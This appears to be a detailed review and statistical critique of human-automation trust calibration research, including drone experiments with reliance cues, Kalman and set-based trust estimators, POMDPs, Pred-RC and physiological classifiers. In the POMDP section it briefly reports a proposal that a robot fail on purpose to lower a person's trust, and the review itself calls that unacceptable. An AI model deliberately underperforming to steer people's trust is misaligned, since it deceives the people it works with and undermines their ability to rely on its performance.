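The no-cue group's manual-choice rate rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, although the storm was easy to see and hear and the indicator showed that the automatic inspection had deteriorated. Okamura and Yamada suggest that participants noticed the indicator but did not have time to learn what it meant for the drone's performance. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, cite the result as evidence that people sometimes pay less attention to information that is always on display.

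Another possible reason is that automatic inspection was faster. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The experimenters estimated that an inspection and the flight to the next checkpoint would take 20 seconds if the inspection was automatic and 25 if it was manual. Someone who made the right choice every time, with six automatic inspections in clear weather and 16 manual ones in the storm, would need 520 seconds, 10 more than allowed. Participants who wanted to finish therefore had a reason to choose automatic inspection even after recognising that it had become unreliable.

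Okamura and Yamada argue that speed had little influence, because participants with cues switched to manual inspection even though it took longer. This shows that a cue can overcome the attraction of a faster option, but people without cues may still have been attracted by it. Every group had the reliability indicator, so the experiment cannot show whether the indicator had no effect or a small one. It does show that a visible storm and the indicator together were not enough to change most people's choices within nine inspections.

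### When conditions change and change back

The first experiment could detect only over-reliance. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a second experiment, in which the weather changed twice so that both over-reliance and under-reliance could occur. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three periods of eight. Some had clear weather, then a storm, then clear weather again, while others began and ended in a storm. The drone was right 88% of the time in clear weather and 50% in the storm. Two of the four groups received the verbal cue, which now appeared for under-reliance as well.

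All 70 participants completed the inspections, so this experiment does not have the first one's problem of missing participants. The 20-minute time limit was generous, since the task took about nine minutes on average, but they still knew that finishing faster would improve their score.

The benchmark also had better support. In a pre-test, 32 other people inspected everything manually, with a success rate of 0.83 in clear weather and 0.79 in the storm. The first experiment had measured manual skill only when participants chose to inspect manually, which may have favoured people who were good at the task. Based on the pre-test, wrongly relying on the drone in the storm lowers the average person's success rate by 29 percentage points, while wrongly inspecting by hand in clear weather lowers it by only five.

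| Group | Manual choices, first period | Second period | Third period | d′, first period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear–storm–clear, no cue (17 people) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.67 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Clear–storm–clear, verbal cue (18) | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| Storm–clear–storm, no cue (21) | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| Storm–clear–storm, verbal cue (14) | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 0.73 |

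In the groups that began in clear weather, the results for over-reliance resemble those of the first experiment. Participants with cues inspected manually much more often when the storm came and returned to the drone afterwards. Participants without cues hardly changed their behaviour. During the storm, participants with and without cues differed by 0.22, about twice the standard error of the difference.

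The evidence on under-reliance is weaker. When the first storm cleared, the group with cues reduced its manual choices significantly, from 0.45 to 0.22, while the group without cues reduced them from 0.46 to 0.32, which was not significant. But Okamura and Yamada tested only for changes within each group. In the clear period, the two groups differed by 0.10, slightly less than the standard error of the difference, so the improvement could easily have happened without the cue.

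In the first storm, the two groups chose manual inspection about equally often (45% and 46% of the time), although only one was receiving cues. This is also hard to reconcile with a strong effect of the cue. The groups' similarity may be partly because the first cue could appear only after the third choice, so cues could influence only five of the eight choices.

The group without cues adapted in the final storm, when its manual-choice rate rose to 0.63, significantly higher than in either the clear period or the first storm. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 inspections had been enough for participants to learn how the drone behaved. If so, the cue may mainly speed up learning that would happen anyway, which would make it most useful to new operators or in rare conditions.

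The instructions may explain part of the difference between the two weather orders. Okamura told participants who began in clear weather that the automatic inspection was almost perfect, but told those who began in the storm only that it was accurate. The stronger claim could have encouraged the first group to keep relying on the drone when the weather changed.

### Problems with the performance scores

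Okamura and Yamada also conclude that the groups with cues performed better and more consistently, but the d′ values only weakly support this. In the first storm of the storm–clear–storm order, the cue group scored 0.88 and the no-cue group 0.53. The two groups inspected manually equally often, so the cue cannot have raised the score by changing how often people used the drone. The difference is also only slightly larger than its standard error.

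In the other order, the no-cue group left 72% of its storm inspections to a drone that could barely distinguish potholes from sound road. The group's d′ should have been about 0.4, like that of the no-cue group in the first experiment, but it was 1.02. Something other than the participants' choices must have raised it, perhaps which photographs appeared in that period or which ones the drone classified correctly. The size of the cue group's advantage is also uncertain. The conference paper gives a storm d′ of 1.02 without cues and 1.29 with them, while Okamura's dissertation gives 1.12 and 1.25, about half the difference.

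### Firing rates in the second experiment

Okamura's dissertation gives the detector's firing rates for the two groups with cues, averaged over the third to fifth checkpoints and over the sixth to eighth checkpoints of each period.

| Group | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear–storm–clear | 0.15, then 0.13 | 0.48, then 0.19 | 0.19, then 0.11 |
| Storm–clear–storm | 0.50, then 0.33 | 0.24, then 0.07 | 0.21, then 0.12 |

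The rate fell within every period, significantly in three of the six. The detector also fired much less at the start of the final storm (0.21) than at the start of the first (0.50). Participants had apparently begun to switch to manual inspection before a cue prompted them.

Some of these declines might have occurred without cues, since the uncued group also inspected more by hand in its second storm. An analyst could check this by applying the same rule to the choices of the uncued groups and comparing the two sets of rates. The comparison would not show whether the timing of the cues mattered, because neither experiment included a group that saw cues at random times.

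### A yes-or-no verdict from three choices

The pre-test supports Okamura and Yamada's suggestion that a future detector should express the degree of miscalibration as a probability. The detector used the same rule and the same message for an error that lowers accuracy by 29 percentage points as for one that lowers it by five. A better detector might wait for more evidence in clear weather, where a late cue does little harm and more people are likely to be better than the drone.

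Replacing the detector's verdict with a probability would not add evidence. Three choices can contain from zero to three mistakes, so a probability calculated from them alone could take only a few values. The detector would need a longer record or more information about each choice to distinguish a brief lapse from a persistent misjudgement.

Fukuchi and Yamada, from the same laboratory, criticise the method for using only the number of wrong choices. It ignores which tasks the operator has seen the system fail at and when the operator received earlier cues. For example, if two participants click the same buttons, the method gives them the same label, even if one has just watched the drone miss an obvious pothole and the other has seen only correct verdicts. The first is probably much closer to switching without help.

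## A test on continuous drone navigation

In the inspection tasks, the drone stopped at each checkpoint and waited for the participant to choose. In the third experiment, Okamura tested the moving-average detector on the navigation course, where participants had to decide quickly. This experiment seems to be the only test of the detector on continuous control.

### The flight

Okamura recruited 36 people (30 men and 6 women) through a Yahoo! Japan crowdsourcing service and randomly assigned them to fly with or without cues. Four of the men strayed too far from the course to complete the experiment. The remaining 32 people were aged 22 to 70, with 17 in the group without cues and 15 in the group with them.

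The course had three equal parts, flown in clear weather, then a storm, then clear weather again. All three had the same curves and climbs, so the route could not cause differences between them. For the storm, Okamura blurred the screen, dimmed it to 40% brightness and added the sound of thunder.

Both groups could see an indicator of the autopilot's reliability throughout. Okamura told them that the autopilot was very reliable, though this could vary with the weather. In the cue group, a message questioning the current mode appeared in front of the drone whenever the detector found a mismatch.

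### Who was steering

The table gives the detector's firing rate in the cue group and the manual-control ratio in both groups. The last two rows come from the averages and standard errors in Okamura's dissertation.

| | First clear period | Storm | Second clear period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error the detector could report | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Firing rate, cue group | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
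| Manual-control ratio with cues (15 people) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Manual-control ratio without cues (17 people) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Difference between the groups | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

People without cues relied too little on the autopilot, steering for two-thirds of the first clear period although its success rate was 0.93. Those in the first inspection experiment had relied too much on the drone, leaving it about four in five inspections. Okamura attributes the manual steering to people seeing the drone drift and stepping in. Steering by hand also took no extra time, unlike inspecting by hand.

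In the cue group, the manual-control ratio rose significantly when the storm began and fell significantly when it ended. Without cues, it did not change significantly (p = 0.22). Okamura again tested each group separately, but his statistics allow a rough comparison between them. When the storm began, the ratio rose by 0.23 with cues and by 0.02 without them, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors, so the groups probably responded differently. When the storm ended, the ratio fell by 0.26 with cues and by 0.12 without them, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors.

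Most of the 0.21 comes from the first clear period, when the cue group was already steering 0.16 less than the other group. During the storm, the groups differed by only 0.05, well within one standard error. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that cues reduce under-reliance and almost none that they reduce over-reliance. The inspection experiments, by contrast, provided better evidence on over-reliance than on under-reliance.

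Even the difference in the first clear period could be partly due to chance. The detector ran from the start of the main flight, so there was no period without cues in which to compare the groups' habits. The cue group may have included more people inclined to leave an autopilot alone.

Averaged over the three parts, the pilot favoured by the benchmark was in control 58% of the time with cues and 48% without. Choosing the pilot by coin toss would give 50%. The cues seem to have improved participants' choices, but those choices were still far from the benchmark's.

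With this threshold, the detector also missed a lot of manual steering. Participants steered for 51% of the first clear period, but the detector fired for only 38% of it, assuming the firing rate is the share of checks that produced a cue. Even if participants were steering whenever the detector fired, they must also have steered for at least 21% of the remaining time.

### Did people fly more accurately?

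Okamura compared the two groups' average cross-track error with that of the 20 people who had flown entirely by hand in the pre-test, and with that of the autopilot alone.

| Who flew | Mean cross-track error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and autopilot, no cues | 3.51 m | 0.38 m |
| Operator and autopilot, with cues | 2.39 m | 0.22 m |
| Operator only | 3.06 m | 0.39 m |
| Autopilot only | 2.72 m | – |

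An overall test found no significant difference among the groups. The comparison between flying with and without cues came close to significance, with t = 2.49 and p = 0.06 after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Okamura regards his hypothesis that cues improve performance as partially confirmed.

Without the adjustment, p would be about 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 0.2 to 2.0 metres. The cues may have improved flight accuracy a lot or hardly at all.

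The dissertation gives the size of this effect as a Cohen's d of 2.77. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A value of 2.77 would mean that the groups barely overlapped, and it does not fit the other statistics. For groups of 17 and 15 people:

```
d = t × square root of (1/17 + 1/15) = 2.49 × 0.354 = 0.88
```

The means and standard errors in the table give almost the same answer. The dissertation also reports 2.77 as the t statistic for a comparison of firing rates, so Okamura may have copied it into the wrong place. An effect of about 0.9 is still large by the usual conventions.

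The cause of the improvement is less clear. Okamura attributes it to better trust calibration, meaning that people chose the right pilot more often. But the difference in who was steering is too small to explain most of the difference in accuracy.

To see this, suppose that manual flying has an average error of 3.06 metres in all weather. Suppose also that the autopilot flies perfectly in clear weather and makes all its errors in the storm, which is the assumption most favourable to the cues. Its average error in the storm would have to be 8.16 metres to give an overall average of 2.72 metres. If the group without cues had the cue group's manual-control ratios, its average error would then be 0.34 metres lower, whereas the observed reduction was 1.12 metres.

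The calculation may fail because it assumes that each pilot flies equally well whenever they have control. People with cues may have picked better moments to take over within each part of the course. People without cues may have disturbed the flight by taking over often and leaving the autopilot to recover from their corrections. The cue group may also have contained better pilots. The flight logs could help separate these explanations, for instance by showing whether the error usually grew or shrank in the seconds after a takeover.

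People without cues did 0.79 metres worse than the autopilot alone, about twice the standard error. They would probably have flown more accurately if they had never touched the keys. The cue group beat the autopilot alone by only 0.33 metres, or 1.5 standard errors, so telling people to leave the autopilot on might have achieved much of what the cues did.

Excluding four participants for flying badly is a further problem, because accuracy is the outcome being compared. Okamura does not report which groups they came from. If each group began with 18 people, the cue group lost three and the other group lost one. If the four participants' errors averaged about 12 metres, including them would erase the difference between the groups. People who strayed too far to finish could easily have been that far off, since the edge of the course was only 5.2 metres from the centre line.

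### Was the detector right?

Okamura interprets the firing rates as evidence that the detector found under-trust in clear weather and over-trust in the storm, but a firing rate shows only how often a detector fires. In all three drone experiments, the weather determined the benchmark, and the same benchmark defined which choices were wrong. The detector's reports were therefore correct by definition, apart from any errors caused by the moving average's lag.

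To find out how accurate the detector is, an experimenter needs a separate judgement of whether each person's reliance was appropriate at each moment. Two figures would then describe its accuracy:

```
hit rate         = time correctly flagged / time when reliance was miscalibrated
false-alarm rate = time wrongly flagged / time when reliance was appropriate
```

Suppose that an operator under-relies on the autopilot for 100 seconds of a 300-second clear period. A good detector and one that fires at random could have the same firing rate:

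| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Firing rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 80 s | 10 s | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| Random detector | 30 s | 60 s | 30% | 30% | 30% |

None of the drone experiments included the separate judgement, so the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. Many of its reports could be false. The spread of manual skill in the pre-test suggests that between a quarter and a third of people fly better than the autopilot in the first clear period. If a third do, and they trigger the detector as often as everyone else, a third of its reports are false. If they trigger it twice as often, which is plausible because good pilots have more reason to fly by hand, half of its reports are false.

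Measuring each person's manual success rate beforehand would provide one independent check. The outcomes of people's choices could provide another. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator of trust calibration based on decisions and their results. A contextual bandit is a version of the gambler's problem in which the gambler learns something about the situation before each choice. The indicator measures how much better people would perform with calibrated trust, without requiring researchers to establish what they think. Using it during a task remains future work, but calculating it afterwards is enough to check a detector's logged reports.

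An outcome-based check would be easiest to apply to the inspections. The experimenters knew which photographs contained potholes, and the program could calculate what the drone would have reported whenever a participant inspected by hand. Applying the check to flight would require simulating whichever pilot was not steering.

### Would cues at random times work as well?

Okamura compared cues from the detector with no cues, both in flight and in the inspections. His comparisons therefore don't separate the effect of receiving a cue from the effect of receiving it at the right time. An inaccurate detector could still appear successful if any occasional reminder makes people think about who should be in control.

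A yoked control group would separate them. The experimenter would pair each new participant with someone from the cue group and replay that person's cues at the same times, regardless of what the new participant was doing. In the navigation task, each cue would name the mode the new participant was using. Both people would receive the same number of cues with the same wording, but only the person from the cue group would receive them in response to their own behaviour.

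If both groups flew equally well, an alarm that went off every minute or so might work as well as the detector. If the yoked group did worse, the difference would be due to the detector's timing. Some yoked cues would still arrive just after conditions had changed, because both participants would meet the storm at about the same point. A third group with cues spread evenly over the flight would show how much this mattered.

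Such an experiment would need more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Okamura found in cross-track error, it would need about 21 people in each group. For an effect half as large, it would need about 85 in each group. The difference between well-timed and badly timed cues is probably smaller than the difference between cues and no cues, so planning for 85 is safer.

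### Obeying the cue

As in the inspections, participants in the navigation test could have followed the cue without reconsidering how well the drone was performing. Okamura's indirect wording may discourage this but cannot rule it out.

The detector reported under-reliance for 38% of the first clear period, which is evidence that participants did not always release the keys as soon as the message appeared. When the detector first reports under-reliance, the automation share has only just fallen to the threshold, so releasing the keys immediately would usually bring it back above the threshold within a few seconds. Many participants evidently kept steering while the message was appearing. But if some of them obeyed it some of the time, that would be enough to produce the difference between the groups.

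Obedience matters because an operator who simply obeys the cues can only be as good as the benchmark. An experimenter could test for obedience by showing some wrong cues and checking whether participants switched as readily after those as after right ones. Another test would be to turn the cues off for the last part of the course and see whether participants continued to choose well. Okamura's detector was active until the finish, so the second clear period cannot show whether participants had learned anything lasting.

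### Why the cue had a milder effect in flight

Okamura acknowledges that the verbal cue had a milder effect in flight than in the inspections. He suspects that reading a message while steering took too much effort, and suggests that a visual symbol or a sound might work better. This is plausible, but there was also less to correct during the storm, because people without cues were already steering 69% of the time, compared with a manual-choice rate of 22% in the storm of the first inspection experiment.

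Too many cues may also have taught people to ignore them. Okamura argues that participants cannot distrust the detector, because it has no visible identity and they do not know it exists. They do see its messages, however, and can notice criticism of a choice that is working well. Okamura accepts that making the detector visible could raise the question of whether people trust it.

*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to an imperfect collision warning aid in a simulated drone task. Participants complied more often with an aid that tended to miss hazards than with one that tended to give false alarms. Reliance, which in research on alarms means carrying on normally while the alarm is silent, was higher with the aid that tended to give false alarms. Both aids warned about collisions rather than the operator's own choices,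 so the comparison with the navigation cues is indirect. Still, if many of those cues were false alarms, the people who received them would probably have become less willing to act on the correct ones.

Okamura also notes that the reliability indicator was simple, and that a display of the autopilot's intentions and plans might have helped people more. He tested cues added to this one basic indicator and did not test a better display, which qualifies his conclusion that cues work better than continuous information. He also notes that he did not examine whether people's general willingness to trust, or their attitude towards robots, affected their response.

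### Replications and later work

As of October 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the navigation experiment. *Calibrating Trust in Human-Drone Cooperative Navigation* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), a robotics conference paper, also covers drone navigation, but it is by the same researchers and from the same year, so it is not an independent replication.

Yamada's group has since applied trust calibration to medicine. In a 2024 project report published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), the researchers describe a prototype workstation on which doctors and an AI system read lung-cancer screening images together. They had also run an experiment with doctors as the readers and were preparing a trust calibration experiment on screening for developmental disorders. Doctors judge each scan separately and have time to think, so these applications are closer to the pothole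 inspections than to flying a drone.

The report also lists an article by Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2024) on how the timing of a robot's beeps affects trust. This is close to the question of cue timing that the drone experiments left open, but a robot's beep differs from a message triggered by the operator's own behaviour.

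## Statistical models as alternatives to a moving average

The drone detector reduces the operator's last 12 seconds to one number and compares it with a threshold. Researchers have built statistical models that use more of the record. These models can estimate the uncertainty of their output and combine the operator's control inputs with other signals, such as gaze. They can also predict the operator's next choice, so that a cue appears before a mistake. Most of them estimate trust, so a detector that used one would still need a benchmark.

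### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter estimates a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as trust, from noisy signals that depend on it. In the simplest version, the quantity drifts at random and one signal measures it with some error. The filter repeats four steps whenever a reading arrives:

```
1. V = previous variance + q
2. G = V / (V + r)
3. new estimate = old estimate + G × (reading - old estimate)
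4. new variance = (1 - G) × V
```

q is the variance of the drift between two readings, and r is the variance of the error in one reading. The gain, G, determines how far each reading moves the estimate. The variance from step 4 measures how uncertain the new estimate is.

Step 3 is the same as G × reading + (1 − G) × old estimate, which is an exponentially weighted average with weight G. After enough readings, the gain settles at a value that depends only on the ratio of the two variances:

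```
G = [square root of (L² + 4L) - L] / 2,   where L = q / r
```

A weight of about 0.02, which matches the drone detector's 100 readings, is the gain when r is 2,500 times q. A designer who chooses this weight therefore assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that the error in a reading is typically 50 times as large as the real change in behaviour between readings. If r were only 100 times q, the gain would be about 0.10 and the estimate would respond roughly five times as fast.

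The filter still trades speed against noise, but the balance depends on two variances that a designer can estimate from data. Unlike a fixed weight, the filter's gain adapts to the available evidence. It is high at the start, when there is little evidence, and rises again after a gap in the readings.

A filter can also give the probability that Okamura wanted a future detector to report. Suppose the estimated automation share is 0.55, the gain is 0.02 and each reading is 0 or 1. The standard deviation of the estimate is then about 0.07, so there is a 76% chance that the operator's underlying share is above 0.5. But this calculation assumes that the readings are independent, and a filter with the wrong noise model will give an overconfident probability. Allowing for the simulator's 1.5-second hold raises the standard deviation to about 0.18 and lowers the probability to 61%.

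### Estimating a driver's trust

In a 2021 driving simulator study, researchers used a fuller version of the filter to estimate trust in a car that drove itself but could not steer around obstacles. An alarm signalled the driver to take over when an obstacle appeared, though for some participants it gave false alarms, missed obstacles or did both. While the car drove, participants searched a screen for a Q among many Os.

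The model assumed that trust changed after each alarm or missed obstacle:

```
new trust = a × old trust + effect of the event + random change
```

The effect differed for correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Between events, the filter corrected its estimate using three signals: the share of time the driver used the automation, averaged over the interval between two events, the share of time they looked at the search task, and the points they scored on it per second. Each trial had 12 events in 10 to 15 minutes, so the estimate changed about once a minute, much less often than in the drone detector.

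A filter combines signals by giving the more precise ones more weight. If the trust score estimated from automation use is 70 with a standard deviation of 20, and the estimate from gaze is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the combined estimate is 54 with a standard deviation of about 9. This works only if the errors in the signals are independent, as the researchers assumed. In their experiment, participants were not allowed to search for letters while driving. A driver who switched off the automation for half an interval also lost that time on the search task, so all three signals would tend to fall together and the filter would count much the same evidence three times.

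The researchers fitted the model to 76 of the 80 participants and tested it on the other four. On a 100-point scale, the typical error was below 10 points for one of these four and below 20 for the other three. An error of 20 points is large enough to confuse moderate trust with high trust, and four people are too few to show how often the filter would fail.

The "true" trust scores in this comparison were also partly reconstructed. Participants rated their trust at the end of each trial, and the researchers worked backwards from that rating using participants' answers about how each event had changed their trust. One participant reported less trust after a false alarm, but then used the automation more, looked at the search task more and scored better on it. The filter's estimate rose, which was an error for trust but would have been correct for reliance.

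The filter did not catch up with one participant's reported trust within 12 events, and the researchers suggest fitting it to each driver. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) provides further evidence that one set of parameters will not suit everyone. In the experiment, 130 people rated their trust in an automated threat detector after each of 100 trials. They fell into three groups: people who updated their trust roughly as probability theory recommends, "disbelievers" whose trust stayed very low, and "oscillators" whose trust swung widely. An oscillator would need a larger q than a disbeliever, and so a higher gain.

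Chung and Yang predicted a person's group from personality and expectations with 70% accuracy. Such predictions might give a new user's filter better starting values, but about three users in ten would still start with the wrong ones.

The search task also makes this filter harder to use elsewhere, because few operators have a second task that a computer can score. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* instead uses driving behaviour during particular traffic events.

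### Predicting reliance up to a minute ahead

A Kalman filter assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, assume only that errors stay within certain bounds. Instead of a best guess with a standard deviation, their method produces a region containing every combination of trust, perceived risk and workload that fits the evidence. It works as follows:

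1. Use the first part of a person's drive to model how these three states change, and which combinations go with using the automation.
2. Every second, enlarge the region to allow for anything that could have changed.
3. Cut away values that do not fit the driver's recent choices between automatic and manual driving.
4. When the driver answers questions about trust, risk and workload at a junction, cut away values that do not fit the answers.
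5. If nothing is left, refit the model at the next set of answers.

For example, one driver was more likely to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the region took less than a tenth of a second, so the method could run in a moving car.

Twenty people drove a simulated car through a route with construction zones. For 11 of the 14 people in the results table, the region overlapped with at least 75% of their answers in the second part of the drive. Many of these percentages are multiples of 25, so each is probably based on about four sets of answers. A large region is also more likely to overlap with answers. For one of the four people with 100% overlap, the region covered 38% of all possible values on average, though for another it covered only 0.4%.

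The predictions of reliance are a better test. The table gives the average area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability of automation use to a moment when the driver used it than to a moment when they did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. The open-loop model predicts the whole second part of the drive from the first part without updates. The particle filter tracks 1,000 weighted estimates of the driver's state and assumes normally distributed errors.

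| Seconds ahead | Open-loop model | Particle filter | Set-based estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

A minute's warning would be very useful because the detector could show a cue before the operator made the mistake. But the differences between methods are small compared with the differences between people. For every method, the standard deviation of scores across people was at least 0.20.

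The predictions also improve as they reach further ahead, which is odd. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a driver's past choices become more informative over longer horizons. The scoring probably contributes too. The open-loop model's prediction for a given moment is the same at every horizon, yet its median AUC rises from 0.73 at 15 seconds to 0.82 at 60 seconds. This can happen only if the longer horizons cover different moments of the drive, which may have been easier to predict.

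The automation in this experiment never failed, though participants did not know that. The study therefore tests whether a model can predict reliance, but not whether it can recognise over-reliance.

### Choosing an intervention

The filters above estimate a person's state but leave the designer to decide how the system should respond. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models both the person's state and the system's possible actions. It has a set of hidden states, such as low and high trust, and specifies the probability of moving between them after each action. It also specifies the probability of each observable behaviour in each state and a reward for each outcome. After each observation, the system updates the probability of every hidden state and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

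Suppose that an operator is in a storm and either overestimates the autopilot or judges it correctly. Assume these probabilities at each check:

| | No cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who overestimates the autopilot continues to do so | 90% | 60% |
| An operator who judges it correctly begins to overestimate it | 10% | 5% |

Assume also that operators leave the autopilot on 90% of the time if they overestimate it and 30% of the time if they do not. If the probability of overestimation starts at 0.60 and no cue appears, one cycle goes like this:

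1. **Predict.** The probability becomes 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58.
2. **Observe.** The operator leaves the autopilot on, which raises the probability to (0.58 × 0.90) / (0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.30), or 0.81.
3. **Compare actions.** At the next check, the operator will leave the autopilot on with probability 0.75 without a cue and 0.60 with one.

Relying on the autopilot in the drone storm lowered the success rate by 0.11, so the cue adds about 0.15 × 0.11, or 0.017, expected successes at the next check. Its effect shrinks by a fifth at each later check, so over a long storm it adds about five times as much in total. If interrupting the operator is as bad as losing 0.05 of a success, a system that considers only the next check won't show the cue, but one that plans further ahead will.

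*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), by Akash and colleagues, applies this method to people using an automated decision aid on a reconnaissance mission. The model estimates trust and workload from whether people follow the aid's recommendations and how quickly they respond, and varies how much the aid explains. Because it tracks workload, the system can withhold an explanation from someone too busy to read it.

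Another team modelled an AI adviser for a radiology task, using three levels of trust. The adviser could show a disclaimer, ask the user for more information or do neither. In simulations, users were most accurate when the model chose among these three options. The researchers based the simulated users on an earlier experiment, so the result depends on how well that experiment describes real people's reactions.

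Measuring the reactions also takes a lot of data. Even with three levels of trust and three actions, a designer has to estimate 18 independent probabilities of moving between levels, plus further probabilities for the behaviour seen at each level. In the drone task, this would mean giving cues to many people at varied times, including times when the cue was wrong.

A system that plans around trust may also choose actions that nobody would want. Chen and colleagues used a POMDP for a robot that cleared a table with a person's help. Fukuchi and Yamada describe how the robot earned trust by starting with an easier task. Chen and colleagues also considered letting the robot fail on purpose to reduce excessive trust, which would be unacceptable in a car or a drone. A designer can prevent this by limiting the system to sending messages.

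### Predicting what a cue will do

Okamura and Yamada's inspection rule cannot produce a cue until the operator has made two wrong choices. Fukuchi and Yamada designed Pred-RC, short for Predictive Reliance Calibrator, to act before the choice. It predicts the probability that a person will give the next task to an AI system, once assuming that the person sees a cue and once assuming that they don't. It then compares both predictions with the AI's probability of success:

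```
gap without cue = |predicted reliance without the cue - AI's success probability|
gap with cue    = |predicted reliance with the cue - AI's success probability|
show the cue if: gap without cue - gap with cue > threshold
```

Fukuchi and Yamada print the last inequality the other way round, but their explanation and examples fit this version. In one example, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The model predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would choose the AI without the cue and a 65.7% chance with it. The cue would therefore reduce the gap between the success and choice probabilities from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so Pred-RC showed it, and the participant chose the AI.

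Participants had to type the characters in 60 distorted images or leave them to the AI. The cue was the AI's confidence in its reading, so unlike the drone cues, it gave information about the system. The AI read 90% of the images from one source correctly, 60% from another and none from the remaining two, so a person who learned to recognise the sources would need few cues.

To train the model, Fukuchi and Yamada collected choices from 151 people who saw cues on randomly selected images. The model's input was the sequence of images, cues and choices so far. The system had no way to determine which answers were correct, so the input also included whether the person's typed answers had matched the AI's. The model predicted choices with 81.6% accuracy on data left out of training, though this figure slightly overstates its accuracy because it is the best result from 50 rounds of training.

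Fukuchi and Yamada then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people and compared them with the 151 who had seen cues at random times. They scored how well people's choices matched the AI's successes and failures. Scores fell as the number of cues fell when timing was random but hardly changed with Pred-RC, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

This comparison is fairly good evidence that the timing of cues matters, and the drone experiments have nothing like it. The evidence would be stronger if Fukuchi and Yamada had randomly assigned people to the two methods instead of reusing the training group. They also compared Pred-RC only with random timing, and an after-the-fact rule might have done just as well with the same number of cues.

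One of their own examples suggests why. A participant gave the first three images to the AI, which failed on all of them. Pred-RC showed no cue, partly because the experimenters had set it to show cues for only about 20% of images. If the benchmark had favoured manual typing, Okamura and Yamada's rule would have produced a cue at the second image. At the fifth image, Pred-RC predicted a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, but the participant typed the answer by hand, having seen the AI fail repeatedly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which most people associated with the AI's successes, and too little to the failures this participant had just seen.

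Pred-RC also does not account for how well the person can do the task, which Fukuchi and Yamada consider an important limitation. It is designed to bring the probability of reliance close to the AI's success probability, whereas the best choice depends on whether P_A or P_H is higher. In the drone storm, where the autopilot succeeded 69% of the time, Pred-RC would target an automation share of 0.69. The overall success rate would then be about 0.72, compared with 0.80 for flying entirely by hand. The limitation mattered less in the typing task, because the AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to either 0% or 100%.

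A designer could keep the two predictions of the operator's choice, with and without a cue, but change the target. The system would then show the cue only if it was predicted to make the better pilot more likely to be in control.

### Classifiers on physiology and gaze

A classifier learns from human-labelled examples to assign signals to categories, such as low or high trust. It might distinguish an attentive operator from an inattentive one when both leave the autopilot on.

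Green and Iqbal (2025), in *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust*, asked 30 people to supervise a robot arm that assembled model sandwiches while they solved word searches. For half of them, the robot put an ingredient in the wrong place in the last two of its four tasks. A wristband with finger sensors recorded pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature, glasses recorded gaze, and a camera recorded facial expressions. Green and Iqbal divided each four-minute task into 30-second windows that started ten seconds apart, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each signal in each window. Their best classifier used every signal except facial expressions and reached 97.5% accuracy in cross-validation.

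Cross-validation means training a classifier on part of the data and testing it on the rest, and the measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers divide the data. This design yields about 22 windows per task, or 2,640 in all, but only 120 trust ratings, because participants rated their trust once after each task. Neighbouring windows share 20 of their 30 seconds and always have the same rating. If researchers divide the windows at random into ten parts, 99% of the test windows with a neighbour on each side will have at least one of those neighbours in the training data. A classifier could then score highly by recognising the person and the session, without learning anything about trust. To show that it works on new people, researchers have to leave all of a person's windows out of the training data at once.

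The labels also limit what the classifier can detect. When the robot made a mistake near the end of a task, the windows before the mistake received the same rating as those after it. A classifier trained on these labels can learn how trust differs between tasks, but it has no examples of trust changing within a task. The 30-second window also has two and a half times the lag of the drone detector's window.

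*PPTP* (2025) reports 81.1% accuracy for three levels of trust in a robot and 74.3% for seven. Physiological signals alone gave 78.5% for three levels, so adding information about task performance improved accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy falls surprisingly little with seven levels, which should be much harder to tell apart. This may be because the classifier is partly recognising people or sessions, which would be about equally easy with any number of levels.

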